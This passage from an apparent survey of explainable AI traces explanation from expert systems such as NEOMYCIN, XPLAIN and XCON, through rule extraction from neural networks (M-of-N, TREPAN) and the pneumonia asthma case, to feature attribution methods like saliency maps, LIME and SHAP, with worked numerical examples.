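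The metarules controlled every question and inference, so NEOMYCIN could explain its strategy from a record of their use. Diane Hasling, Glenn Rennels and Clancey rewrote MYCIN's WHY and HOW to use this record. The new versions worked up through the tasks, mentioning those that had changed the focus of the consultation, for instance from a list of diseases to one disease, and skipping those that only applied rules. A student who asked the reason for a question about seizures could learn that NEOMYCIN was testing the hypothesis of meningitis and how it had chosen that hypothesis.

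NEOMYCIN was only a partial remedy. It did not represent the medical reasons for its rules, and Clancey deliberately steered his interviews with physicians away from what he called the "bottomless pit" of support explanations. Nobody could justify the order of some of the metarules, because there was no theory of which should come first, so they had the same problem as the original rules to a lesser degree. The conversion also took many hours with the people who had written the original rules, who had to help work out what their clauses were for.

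In 1993 Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and support held up, but he had become more doubtful about making everything explicit. A program can follow the advice "ask general questions first" unconditionally. If its builders replace the advice with the reasons for it, such as being in a hurry or expecting the answer to be no, the program needs more information before it can act and may not follow the advice when it would have helped.

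### A program that records why it was written

William Swartout, at MIT, concentrated on the reasons that Clancey had set aside. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. An effective dose is not far below a poisonous one, and patients vary in their sensitivity.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say aloud any questions that occurred to them. The trials were informal and he did not formally analyse the results (Swartout 1983, *XPLAIN*), but he noticed three types of question. Some users asked how the program had calculated a figure. Some asked for a justification, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Others did not understand the program's questions. One, for example, could not tell whether kidney function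 was "stable" if it was abnormal but not changing. The program could answer only the first type. Swartout went on to work on justifications and did not address the confusion over terms.

The advisor already produced explanations by translating its code into English, much as MYCIN did. When a user asked how it handled calcium, it printed that if the level in the blood was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, it set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and added hypercalcemia to "the reasons of reduction". The translation was faithful to the code, but it included record-keeping that could only puzzle a doctor. She had to guess that the program was about to lower the dose, and nothing in the text explained what calcium had to do with digitalis.

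The programmer had known the answer when writing the code, but the code ran just as well without it. Swartout compares this to following a recipe, where one can "bake a cake without ever knowing why the flour or baking powder is there". His solution, a system called XPLAIN, used a second program to write the advisor and record its reasons.

1. People enter a domain model, which contains the facts of the subject as causal links. Digitalis increases the heart's automaticity, which is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. High calcium and low potassium increase it too. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. The model contains no advice about what to do.

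2. People also enter domain principles, which are general methods with blanks in them. One is for anticipating a drug's toxicity. It looks for any finding that can cause a dangerous change which more of the drug can also cause. If the patient has that finding, the method is to reduce the dose, and otherwise to leave the dose alone. The principle mentions neither calcium nor digitalis.

3. An automatic programmer, the Writer, starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and divides it into narrower goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It finds the principle for that goal and searches the domain model for findings that fit. High calcium and low potassium both do, so it writes a step for each. It continues until every goal has become a basic operation that the computer can carry out.

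4. The Writer leaves behind a refinement structure, a tree that shows which goal each step serves. With it, XPLAIN keeps the principle behind each step and the causal facts that filled its blanks.

When the finished advisor prompts the doctor for the patient's calcium level and she types "why?", the explanation routines find that step in the tree. They print the goal above it, then the causal facts, then the step itself. The doctor reads that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that high calcium also increases automaticity, and that the program will therefore reduce the dose if it finds high calcium. If she has just asked the same question about potassium, the routines print a shorter answer that points out the similarity.

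The Writer also has to decide what happens to a patient with both high calcium and low potassium. It could reduce the dose once or twice. It checks the domain model to confirm that neither condition causes the other and that their effects add up, and then arranges for both reductions. To make sure that repeated reductions never produce a negative dose, it makes each one a multiplication by a number below 1. In one published run, the patient's calcium was 13, above the threshold of 11, and the new dose was

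0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

XPLAIN can print this formula and explain why the dose should be lower, but not why the number is 0.8. The causal links carry no weights, so the Writer prompts the developer for a number when one is needed. The new program therefore has no better justification for the size of the reduction than the old one had for 0.75. It also cannot explain the check on whether the effects add up, although Swartout concedes that this is partly a medical question that a doctor might reasonably ask.

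Swartout reports no test of whether doctors understood these explanations better or made better decisions with them. The best evidence for his method is a mistake it exposed. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as another condition that made patients more sensitive to digitalis, and it set a reduction factor of 0.67. When Swartout tried to add myxedema to the domain model, its effect did not add to the others as the principle required. He went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. It does not make the patient more sensitive to the drug, so the program should have adjusted its estimate of excretion instead. A trace would still have shown the 0.67 factor, and a doctor reading it would have had little reason to object.

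### Somebody has to supply the reasons

XPLAIN's reasons all came from people, who had to enter each causal link, principle and constant in a form the software could process, including facts the advisor did not need in order to run. If they had entered a false link, XPLAIN would have printed it as fluently as a true one.

Swartout first intended to write the record of design decisions by hand, but by *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) he had replaced that plan with an automatic programmer. He had feared automatic programming would be too hard, but came to believe that most of the work lay in representing the knowledge, which good explanations would require anyway. He suspected there was no easier way to produce explanations based on a real understanding of the program.

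His own system only partly supports this. It recreated major portions of the advisor, but not the routines for judging whether the drug was working or for adjusting later doses. He expected the remaining work to be substantial but straightforward. Reusing the principles would save some work, because the principle for anticipating toxicity would also apply to other drugs once someone had supplied the causal facts about them.

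XPLAIN's answers are faithful in a different sense from MYCIN's. MYCIN's history tree records what happened in one consultation, whereas XPLAIN's refinement structure records how the Writer derived the program before any patient was involved. When the finished advisor lowers a dose, it compares a number with a threshold and multiplies. "Increased calcium causes increased automaticity" is a true account of why that step is in the program, but the program does not reason about automaticity when it runs.

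Swartout, Robert Neches and Johanna Moore extended the approach in the Explainable Expert Systems project during the 1980s. Their framework represented more kinds of design knowledge separately, including definitions of terms, which XPLAIN had not handled.

### Adapting the explanation to the user

Even with a complete set of reasons, a system must still choose which ones to give a particular person. The chain of reasons behind the tetracycline rule is too long for a pharmacologist and perhaps too short for a student. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (1981) describes their prototype, which chose the steps to mention based on users' ratings of their own expertise from 1 to 10.

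Whoever entered a concept into the system also gave it a complexity value. The program mentioned concepts whose complexity lay between the user's expertise and an upper limit, normally two points higher. It connected the chain across any concepts it left out and always mentioned both ends. When the user asked for more detail, the program raised the limit by another two points. Each concept also had a separate importance value, because a simple idea can still be essential to the explanation.

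In their example, a user with an expertise rating of 3 asks how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. The program answers that the gland raises the calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. When the user asks for more detail, the program adds that the gland increases the breakdown of bone, which raises the calcium in the blood and then in the urine. The user then changes the rating to 7 and asks how the gland breaks down bone. This answer includes cyclic AMP, a chemical messenger, and osteoclasts, the cells that break bone down.

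The shorter answers omit steps but contain nothing false, so long as the full chain is correct. Using a single number for a user's expertise is a weakness, because a heart specialist may know little about hormones. Wallis and Shortliffe suggest that a better system would estimate expertise separately for different subjects and correct itself when a user asked about something it had assumed they knew. Their prototype did neither and had no English interface. They simplified the questions in their published examples for the reader.

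Moore and Swartout (1989) argued in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* that a program will often misjudge its user and should be able to recover. Their program advised people on how to improve LISP code. It planned each explanation and recorded what each part was meant to achieve. If the user typed only "Huh?", the program could look up what the explanation was meant to get across and try another way, perhaps with an example. Clancey cites this work when he admits that in his own he had thought of explanation as a transfer of knowledge from expert to program to user, and had not considered that two parties might construct an explanation together.

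### Giving up some faithfulness

Good teachers sometimes say things that are not quite true. Swartout calls these "white lies" and gives an example from the digitalis program. An early version reduced the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while a later one reduced it more the lower the potassium was. The threshold rule is easier to understand, so a teacher might describe it first and correct it afterwards. XPLAIN could leave out details but could not distort them in this way. Swartout proposed keeping old versions of a program to supply simpler explanations, with a record of how they differed from the current one so that the user could learn the correct version later.

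Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation*, moved further from the rule trace. They argued that a trace suits the engineers who maintain a program, but that the program's users need something organised quite differently. They treated explanation as a separate problem that requires its own knowledge. Their explanation program takes the expert system's conclusion and builds an argument for it, adding information the expert system never used and leaving out steps that would not help the user. Similarly, a doctor who reached a diagnosis after two wrong guesses will usually present the evidence for it in a sensible order and leave out the guesses.

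A reconstructed explanation is a reasonable way to justify a conclusion, but it no longer records how the program reached it. Suppose the antibiotic program recommends drug B because of a faulty rule, and drug B happens to be a good choice. A trace would list the faulty rule, and an expert might notice it. A reconstructed explanation would give sound medical reasons for drug B, and the fault would remain until it produced a bad recommendation for another patient. This matters a great deal if the user is using the explanation to decide whether to rely on the program next time, but less if she only has to decide about the present patient and can check the argument herself.

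### Experiments with users

These designs rested mostly on argument and example. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared the main types of explanation directly. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system that offered a trace of its reasoning, a justification, and an account of its strategy. The experimenters measured how these explanations changed the auditors' belief in the conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications had the strongest effect.

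This fits what Clancey and Swartout had said a trace lacked. But the study had only twenty participants, and it measured whether they believed the system's conclusions, not whether their trust was appropriate. An explanation that made auditors accept wrong advice as readily as right advice would also have scored well. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, users would also find it hardest to notice that a good justification had persuaded them of something false.

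In *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed the existing experiments on explanation, most of which used expert systems or similar programs. They concluded that well-designed explanations could improve users' performance, learning and opinion of the system. Like Ye and Johnson, they favoured explanations that justify the advice. They found that people mainly want an explanation when something looks wrong, when they are trying to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to continue a task.

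They also found that people will not use explanations that take too much effort to obtain, and they recommended showing explanations automatically where this would not get in the way. MYCIN's designers had already seen a similar problem. A doctor could add a number to WHY to get several rules combined into one answer instead of repeating the command. Wallis and Shortliffe report that users seldom did so, because they had to work out for themselves when a summary would be useful and how much detail to ask for.

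## Why rule traces do not explain learned models

Clancey and Swartout wanted people to record the reasons behind an expert system's rules, but getting the rules was already hard. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie treats getting knowledge from human experts, in a form complete enough for a computer to use, as the critical problem in building such a program. Michie reviews an alternative in which experts supply examples of their decisions and software works out the rules.

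*Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes MACIE, an expert system whose knowledge base was a trained neural network instead of stored rules. Gallant tried it on an imaginary company that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons and has to diagnose faults from unreliable gauges. The two hydrogen gauges are wrong 15% and 25% of the time. Someone writing rules by hand might begin with "if a hydrogen gauge shows a problem, conclude that there is one", but would then have to decide whether one gauge is enough, how certain the conclusion is, and what to do if the other readings disagree.

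Training took about a minute. The network got about 810 of every 1,000 noisy test cases right, while always giving the most frequent answer would have got 513 right. It diagnosed a hydrogen fault when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, if the other readings fitted that fault. Gallant doubted that anyone could write an equally good system by hand, but he doesn't report trying to write one.

Developers had good reasons to give up hand-written rules, which took a lot of work to obtain and were brittle when the data were noisy. But they also lost MYCIN's kind of explanation because, as the 1991 magazine article *Neural Nets Tell Why* pointed out, it is hard to get a symbolic explanation out of numerical weights.

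### A complete trace that explains little

The argument behind this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A trace explains a decision only if its steps are in terms that the reader already uses.
2. The steps of a trained network are weighted sums and thresholds over hidden units that nobody has named.
3. So a network's complete trace is available and faithful, but it explains little.

MYCIN's designers had already accepted that users must understand a trace's terms to follow it, since they relied on rules written in the ordinary concepts of infectious disease. Chari and colleagues say that an explanation must use familiar terms to be understandable, and suggest that a system define any terms the user may not know. A definition would help a doctor who had never seen the word "facultative", but the system has no definition to give for a hidden unit.

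Training alone is not enough to understand a learned model. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020) imagine a complete theory of cancer, written in mathematics like a theory in physics. Doctors could not read it, but a few specialists could, because its symbols would stand for something. With a learned model, even an engineer who reads weighted sums fluently may not know what a particular sum measures.

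A very small network shows the difference. Suppose two laboratories test the same specimen for bacteria, and the network orders a repeat test when exactly one of them finds any. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or. Each input is 1 if that laboratory found bacteria and 0 if it did not. There are two hidden units and an output unit, and each produces 1 if its weighted sum exceeds its threshold and 0 if not. When only the first laboratory finds bacteria, the complete trace is:

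- Hidden unit 1: 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, which exceeds 0.5, so the unit produces 1.
- Hidden unit 2: 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, which does not exceed 1.5, so the unit produces 0.
- Output unit: 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 1, which exceeds 0.5, so the network orders a repeat test.

A complete trace of a learned model's arithmetic is as faithful as any explanation MYCIN printed. But if the model recommends repeating a test, a doctor who checked all the arithmetic would still not know why she should repeat it.

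Running the network on the other possible inputs shows what each hidden unit computes. Hidden unit 1 produces 1 whenever at least one laboratory finds bacteria, so it computes "or". Hidden unit 2 produces 1 only when both do, so it computes "and". Naming the units this way turns the trace into an explanation without changing any of the numbers: at least one laboratory found bacteria, but not both, so repeat the test.

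The names are claims about the network, and they could be false. Another network could have one hidden unit that responds when only the first laboratory finds bacteria and another that responds when only the second does. It would order the same repeat tests, but "or" and "and" would misdescribe its units. Naming the units correctly requires examining how they respond, as well as what the network outputs. Here that meant checking four cases, but with twenty yes-or-no inputs there would be 1,048,576.

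### Units without a single meaning

So far every hidden unit has had a name waiting for it. That need not be so. Suppose an extra layer mixes the results of "or" and "and" before they reach the output unit:

P = 0.6 × or + 0.8 × and

Q = 0.8 × or − 0.6 × and

The output unit now orders a repeat test when −0.2P + 1.4Q exceeds 0.5.

| Laboratories that found bacteria | P | Q | −0.2P + 1.4Q |
|---|---|---|---|
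| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Both | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The network gives the same answers as before. P and Q together contain the same information as "or" and "and", but neither unit represents just one of them. P could be described as a rough count of the laboratories that found bacteria. No ordinary word describes Q, which is high when one laboratory found bacteria, low when two did and zero when none did. Anyone who knows the two formulas can undo the mixture, but training does not provide them.

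Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called this arrangement a distributed representation in 1986. The network represents each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. One advantage is that similar things can have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to others.

People can still interpret some hidden units. In the same year Hinton trained a network on the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The network's only information about these people was who was related to whom. Hinton found that some of the six hidden units that encoded a person represented nationality, generation or branch of the family. He could recognise these properties because he already knew the family trees.

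Smolensky, in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that in such networks the exact laws hold between individual units, while familiar concepts correspond to patterns over many of them. A description in terms of concepts and rules can then be only approximate. If he was right, people trying to recover rules from a network of this kind should expect some error however good their method is. (Later work on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, makes the naming problem harder still.)

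### Nobody to supply the reasons

XPLAIN could justify a program's steps only because people had supplied the principles and medical facts behind them. If an engineer had designed the laboratory network by hand, she could likewise have recorded that she set hidden unit 2's threshold to 1.5 so that one positive result alone would not activate it.

No one has a reason for giving a particular weight its value during training. The training software could log every change it makes, but each entry would record the same reason, that the change was calculated to reduce the error on the cases just processed. The log would accurately record how the network was produced, but it would be far longer than the list of the network's weights.

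A weight may still work for a good reason. In Zednik's story about the tanks, the reason was the weather in the training photographs. But a person has to discover the reason, since nobody knew it when the training software set the weight.

### Attempts to recover the rules

MACIE justified its conclusions by printing IF-THEN rules, although its knowledge base contained none. It could do this because a network's weights can imply rules. In one of Gallant's examples, three possible conclusions have running totals of 1, −3 and 4, and the highest total wins. One reading is known to be true and two are missing. The best and worst conclusions are 7 apart, and the missing readings can change that gap by at most 2, so the program can already reject the worst conclusion. The rule "If this reading is true, reject that conclusion" is therefore correct for this network.

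The lemonade network had no hidden units, so such rules could link named gauges directly to named faults. For networks with hidden units, researchers looked for combinations of inputs that were certain to activate each unit, and wrote each combination as a rule. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Alexander and Mozer (1995), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, considered rules of the form "at least n of these m conditions hold", which gives 393,660 candidates for a unit with 10 inputs and over 46 billion for one with 20. They used the unit's weights to avoid generating them all.

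Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, named the hidden units from the start. They took rules from the biological literature, built a network with a unit for each term in the rules, trained it on examples, and then turned it back into rules. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The published rules were too strict and recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data.

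Their method, M-of-N, groups a unit's connections by similar weight and gives each connection its group's average. In their example, a unit has four connections with a weight of 1.1 and three with a weight of 6.1. One heavy connection and all four light ones add up to 10.5, while two heavy ones alone add up to 12.2. The unit's threshold lies between these totals, so the light connections never affect whether the unit is active, and the method deletes them. This leaves a rule that a person can read, which is that the unit is active if at least two of the three heavy inputs are.

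For promoters, nine rules replaced a network of about 3,000 connections. Their accuracy on new examples was statistically indistinguishable from the network's. The nine rules also showed that, after training, the network did not use the published rules about the twist of the DNA helix, a finding that a biologist could use. Towell and Shavlik admit that the nine rules were "somewhat murky". Five of them were still weighted sums, although over named positions in the DNA.

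They also measured fidelity, the share of examples on which the rules and the network gave the same answer. In their other task, finding the points in a gene where superfluous DNA begins or ends, the rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples. They agreed 95% of the time when the network was right, but only 31% of the time when it was wrong. For promoters, they agreed 98% of the time when the network was right and 10% when it was wrong. The networks made few mistakes on these examples, so the low figures rest on few cases, but the difference is very large.

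Whether it is bad for extracted rules to leave out the network's mistakes depends on what the rules are for. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* follows Zhou in treating rule extraction *using* a network as a separate aim, where the goal is accurate rules that will eventually replace the network. Leaving out the network's mistakes is then an improvement. Towell and Shavlik think their rules sometimes did better than the network because extraction removed connections that fitted only accidents of the training data. But someone who keeps the network and reads the rules to find out when it will fail cannot rely on them, because the rules are least faithful in those cases.

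The method also assumes that training leaves the units' meanings roughly unchanged, which Towell and Shavlik found was usually true. They warn, however, that if the original rules lack a term the network needs, training will change an existing unit to represent it. The extracted rule would then use a name that no longer describes the unit. The method also requires a set of roughly correct rules to start with.

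### A tree that imitates the network

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik removed that requirement in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their method, TREPAN, fits a decision tree to the network's answers without ever examining the hidden units, and it can run the network on as many new cases as it needs.

It adds questions where they will improve the imitation most. The priority of a branch is

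share of cases that reach it × (1 − fidelity on those cases).

A branch that receives 40% of cases and already matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% of cases and matches the network on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends that branch first. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data deep in the tree, because few training cases get that far. TREPAN generates more cases that fit the answers already given along the branch and labels them with the network's output. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. In the experiments, it stopped at 15 questions to keep the tree readable.

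Craven and Shavlik compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data. These are their results on test cases:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
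| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

TREPAN worked well for producing small, accurate trees. They were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference on promoters could have been chance. The trees are less convincing as explanations of the networks. On both DNA tasks, the tree disagreed with the network more often than the network misclassified the DNA. On promoters, the tree disagreed with the network in about one case in seven, while the network was wrong in fewer than one in ten.

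Even perfect fidelity would show only that the tree gives the same answers as the network. For the laboratory network, TREPAN's tree could check whether the first laboratory found bacteria and then whether the second did, and it would be right in all four cases. TREPAN would produce the same tree for the network with "or" and "and" units, the one with P and Q, and the one whose units respond to a single laboratory. The tree doesn't show how any of these networks reaches its answers, so agreement on outputs is not enough to make an explanation faithful.

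### Pixels are not terms

Craven and Shavlik reported that TREPAN scaled well to large networks, and by the standards of the time it did. Their networks had one hidden layer with at most 40 units, and their largest task had 64 inputs. The image network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012 had about 60 million weights and took in 150,528 numbers for each colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

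TREPAN can in principle run on a network of any size, because it needs only the network's outputs. But while the questions in the heart-disease tree concern things a doctor already thinks about, such as a patient's age, each question in a tree for photographs would concern the brightness of one pixel. No single pixel means much, and a cat can appear anywhere in the picture. A tree of 15 such questions would imitate the network badly, and a tree large enough to imitate it well would be no easier to read than the weights. Inventing cases would not help much either, because TREPAN draws each input separately, and a picture made that way looks like static.

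Even in text, where words have meanings, the effect of a word depends on the words around it. "Not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but a rule that checks only whether it occurs somewhere in a review is little help in judging whether the reviewer liked the film.

Methods that examine the network's internals work no better. M-of-N would need roughly correct rules for recognising a cat, which nobody has. It also assumes that each unit is either fully active or inactive, and so can be treated as true or false, but in many later networks a hidden unit's activation has no upper limit. Later methods such as LIME kept TREPAN's approach of imitating a model from outside, but without describing the whole model at once.

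### The asthma rule

The pneumonia case from the opening section shows how useful readable rules can be, and why people worried about models without them. In *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality*, Cooper and colleagues (1997) built eight models to predict from a first examination whether a patient would die, to help doctors decide which patients they could safely treat at home. They built the models on 9,847 cases and tested them on another 4,352.

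*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the wider project. On one set of data, given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death came from a rule-learning program, which was less accurate than the networks. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home.

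The team could have corrected how the network handled asthma once they knew about the problem. But they feared it had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, so they rejected it and chose logistic regression.

The 2015 paper shows that their worry was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the pneumonia data with a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, along with terms for some pairs of facts. A doctor can look at each curve and correct it. The model found the asthma pattern again, and it also scored patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk. The model was at least as accurate as the less readable methods they compared it with.

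It is unclear how much accuracy the team gave up for the sake of understanding, although the case is often described as such a sacrifice. The main measure in the 1997 paper was the share of patients who died among those a model expected to survive, and all eight models were within one percentage point of one another. The error rates were so low that even a difference of that size could matter to patients, but it is much smaller than the gap between 77% and 86%.

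Researchers could also have tested the network for this fault without a readable model, by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and comparing the two predictions. But they would have had to suspect asthma first. The rule-learning program showed the pattern to people who were not looking for it, and they saw immediately that it was dangerous because it was in their own terms.

### Rules that people cannot follow, and learned models that they can

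One objection is that hand-written rules could be hard to follow too. The best-known example is XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began in 1978 for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked customers' orders and worked out which components each computer needed. It was a commercial success and had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. It grew from about 700 rules to 6,200 by 1987, with half of them changing every year, and had over 10,000 by 1989. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that keeping such a program up to date had become exceedingly difficult.

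Each of XCON's rules was readable, but it was hard to know what thousands of them would do together. A maintainer could not work out from the trace of one order how a changed rule would affect the next. A trace needs familiar terms to explain a decision, but familiar terms are not enough. Expert systems therefore look less explainable than MYCIN alone would suggest. This does not make networks more explainable, because someone puzzled by an XCON rule could at least ask the person who wrote it, whereas nobody wrote a network's learned weights.

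The other objection, that some learned models can be read, is correct. The asthma rule came from one. In a short decision tree or list of rules, every step concerns a named fact about the case, so a trace explains the decision in much the same way as MYCIN's did. Traces fail when a model's intermediate steps have no names, and not all learned models have such steps. But even a readable learned model does not include the reasons for its rules. The asthma rule did not mention intensive care, just as MYCIN's tetracycline rule did not mention teeth, and in both cases a person had to supply the reason.

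Emmert-Streib and colleagues recommend comparing readable and unreadable models before choosing, and using a readable one, such as a decision tree, wherever it performs well enough. Cynthia Rudin argues more strongly for readable models in high-stakes decisions. How much accuracy a readable model loses varies considerably by task. On the heart-disease data, the network was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the tree learned directly from the cases, while on the votes in Congress the difference was only 3 points. For photographs and ordinary text, readable models were far less accurate, so researchers who wanted explanations had to find ways to get them from the networks.

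## Explaining a model from outside: surrogate models and feature attribution

TREPAN's tree was a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate another model's outputs. No short tree could imitate a network that classifies photographs. From about 2013, researchers tried the less ambitious task of explaining one output at a time. A doctor who wants to know why a network found pneumonia in an X-ray may only need to know which parts of that image influenced the result. A feature attribution gives each part a score for its influence.

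These are post hoc explanations, because a separate method produces them after training without changing the model. DARPA's program later used the name "model induction" for inferring an explanation from a black box's behaviour.

### Which pixels matter

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score that a network gives to a class such as "dog". This would be easy if the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, because the size of each weight would be the answer. A deep network has no such fixed weight for each pixel. But for very small changes to one particular photograph, it behaves almost like a weighted sum, and the weight of pixel i is the gradient

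wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the class score S changes as the pixel's value xᵢ changes. Ignoring the sign and displaying each rate as a brightness gives a saliency map. (In a colour picture each pixel has three values, and the map uses the largest rate.) One backward pass through the network, the calculation that training already relies on, yields the rates for all the pixels at once.

The bright pixels tended to lie on the object. Simonyan and his colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, although their network had learned only what each training picture contained, not where. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. So the gradients contain information about where the object is. But the competition did not quite test faithfulness, because if a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water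 and do badly.

Gradients can also miss features that the network relies on. Suppose either the ears or the snout is enough to push the score for "dog" to its maximum. When both are present, a slight change to either makes no difference, so both get a gradient near zero. Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, addresses this by gradually changing a baseline, such as a black picture, into the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the real picture and its output for the baseline.

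### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) returned to surrogate models in *Why Should I Trust You?*, but fitted each one to the neighbourhood of a single case. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), needs only the model's outputs. Whatever inputs the model itself uses, the surrogate works with parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels rather than single pixels.

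To explain why a model classified a film review as positive, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the review, each with a random selection of words removed. (For a photograph, it greys out patches.)
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. Copies close to the original count most.
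4. It selects a small number of words, K, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's outputs from the presence or absence of those words. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

Here f is the model, z is an altered copy and π(z) is that copy's weight from step 3. L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near this case, and Ω penalises complexity. In this version, Ω rules out any surrogate with more than K words. Explaining a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining the prediction of Google's Inception network for one photograph took about ten minutes.

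Ribeiro and his colleagues tested faithfulness on readable models that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words LIME should find. On average, it found more than 90% of them. This is direct evidence of faithfulness, but only for models simple enough not to need LIME. They also describe two cases where the method fails. Highlighting patches of an image cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit it well. LIME can at least detect the second problem by comparing the surrogate's outputs with the model's.

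### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods produce the same kind of explanation, a base value plus one score for each input that is present. They then asked which scores would meet three conditions. Local accuracy requires the base value and the scores to add up to the model's output for the case being explained. Missingness requires an absent input to score zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its score does not fall.

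Only one set of scores meets all three conditions. These are the Shapley values, which game theorists devised in the 1950s for dividing a joint profit among partners. Lundberg and Lee called their method SHAP. The score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ].

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The sum is therefore the average change in the output when i is added, taken over all orders of adding the inputs one at a time.

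Suppose a model scores a patient's risk from two findings, A and B. It gives 0 with neither finding, 10 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 30 with both. This patient has both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 20 |
| B, then A | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 10 |

The calculation soon takes too long as the number of inputs grows, because 20 inputs form over a million groups. The software therefore estimates the scores from a sample. Lundberg and Lee also proved that weighting the altered copies in a particular way makes a LIME-style fit produce Shapley values.

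A harder problem is that most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP replaces the missing input with values from other cases and averages the model's outputs. For simplicity, the software usually draws these values without regard to the case's other inputs. It may therefore run the model on a patient recorded as both male and pregnant, and the resulting output will affect the scores.

### Two models with the same scores

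A second model adds 20 for finding A and 10 for finding B. The order of the findings makes no difference, so A's Shapley value is 20 and B's is 10, as before.

| Findings present | Interacting model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 20 |
| B only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |
| **SHAP scores when both are present** | **A 20, B 10** | **A 20, B 10** |

In the interacting model, B matters only if the patient also has A. The scores do not show this, and it could affect the decision of a doctor who can treat only B. Removing B lowers the output by 20 in the interacting model but by 10 in the additive one. The scores are correct shares of the output under Shapley's definition, but they don't describe how the model computes that output. A reader who takes B's score as the effect of removing B will be wrong about one of the models.

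This does not settle whether the patient would be safer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen set of reference cases. The scores become causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and that are even less often true.

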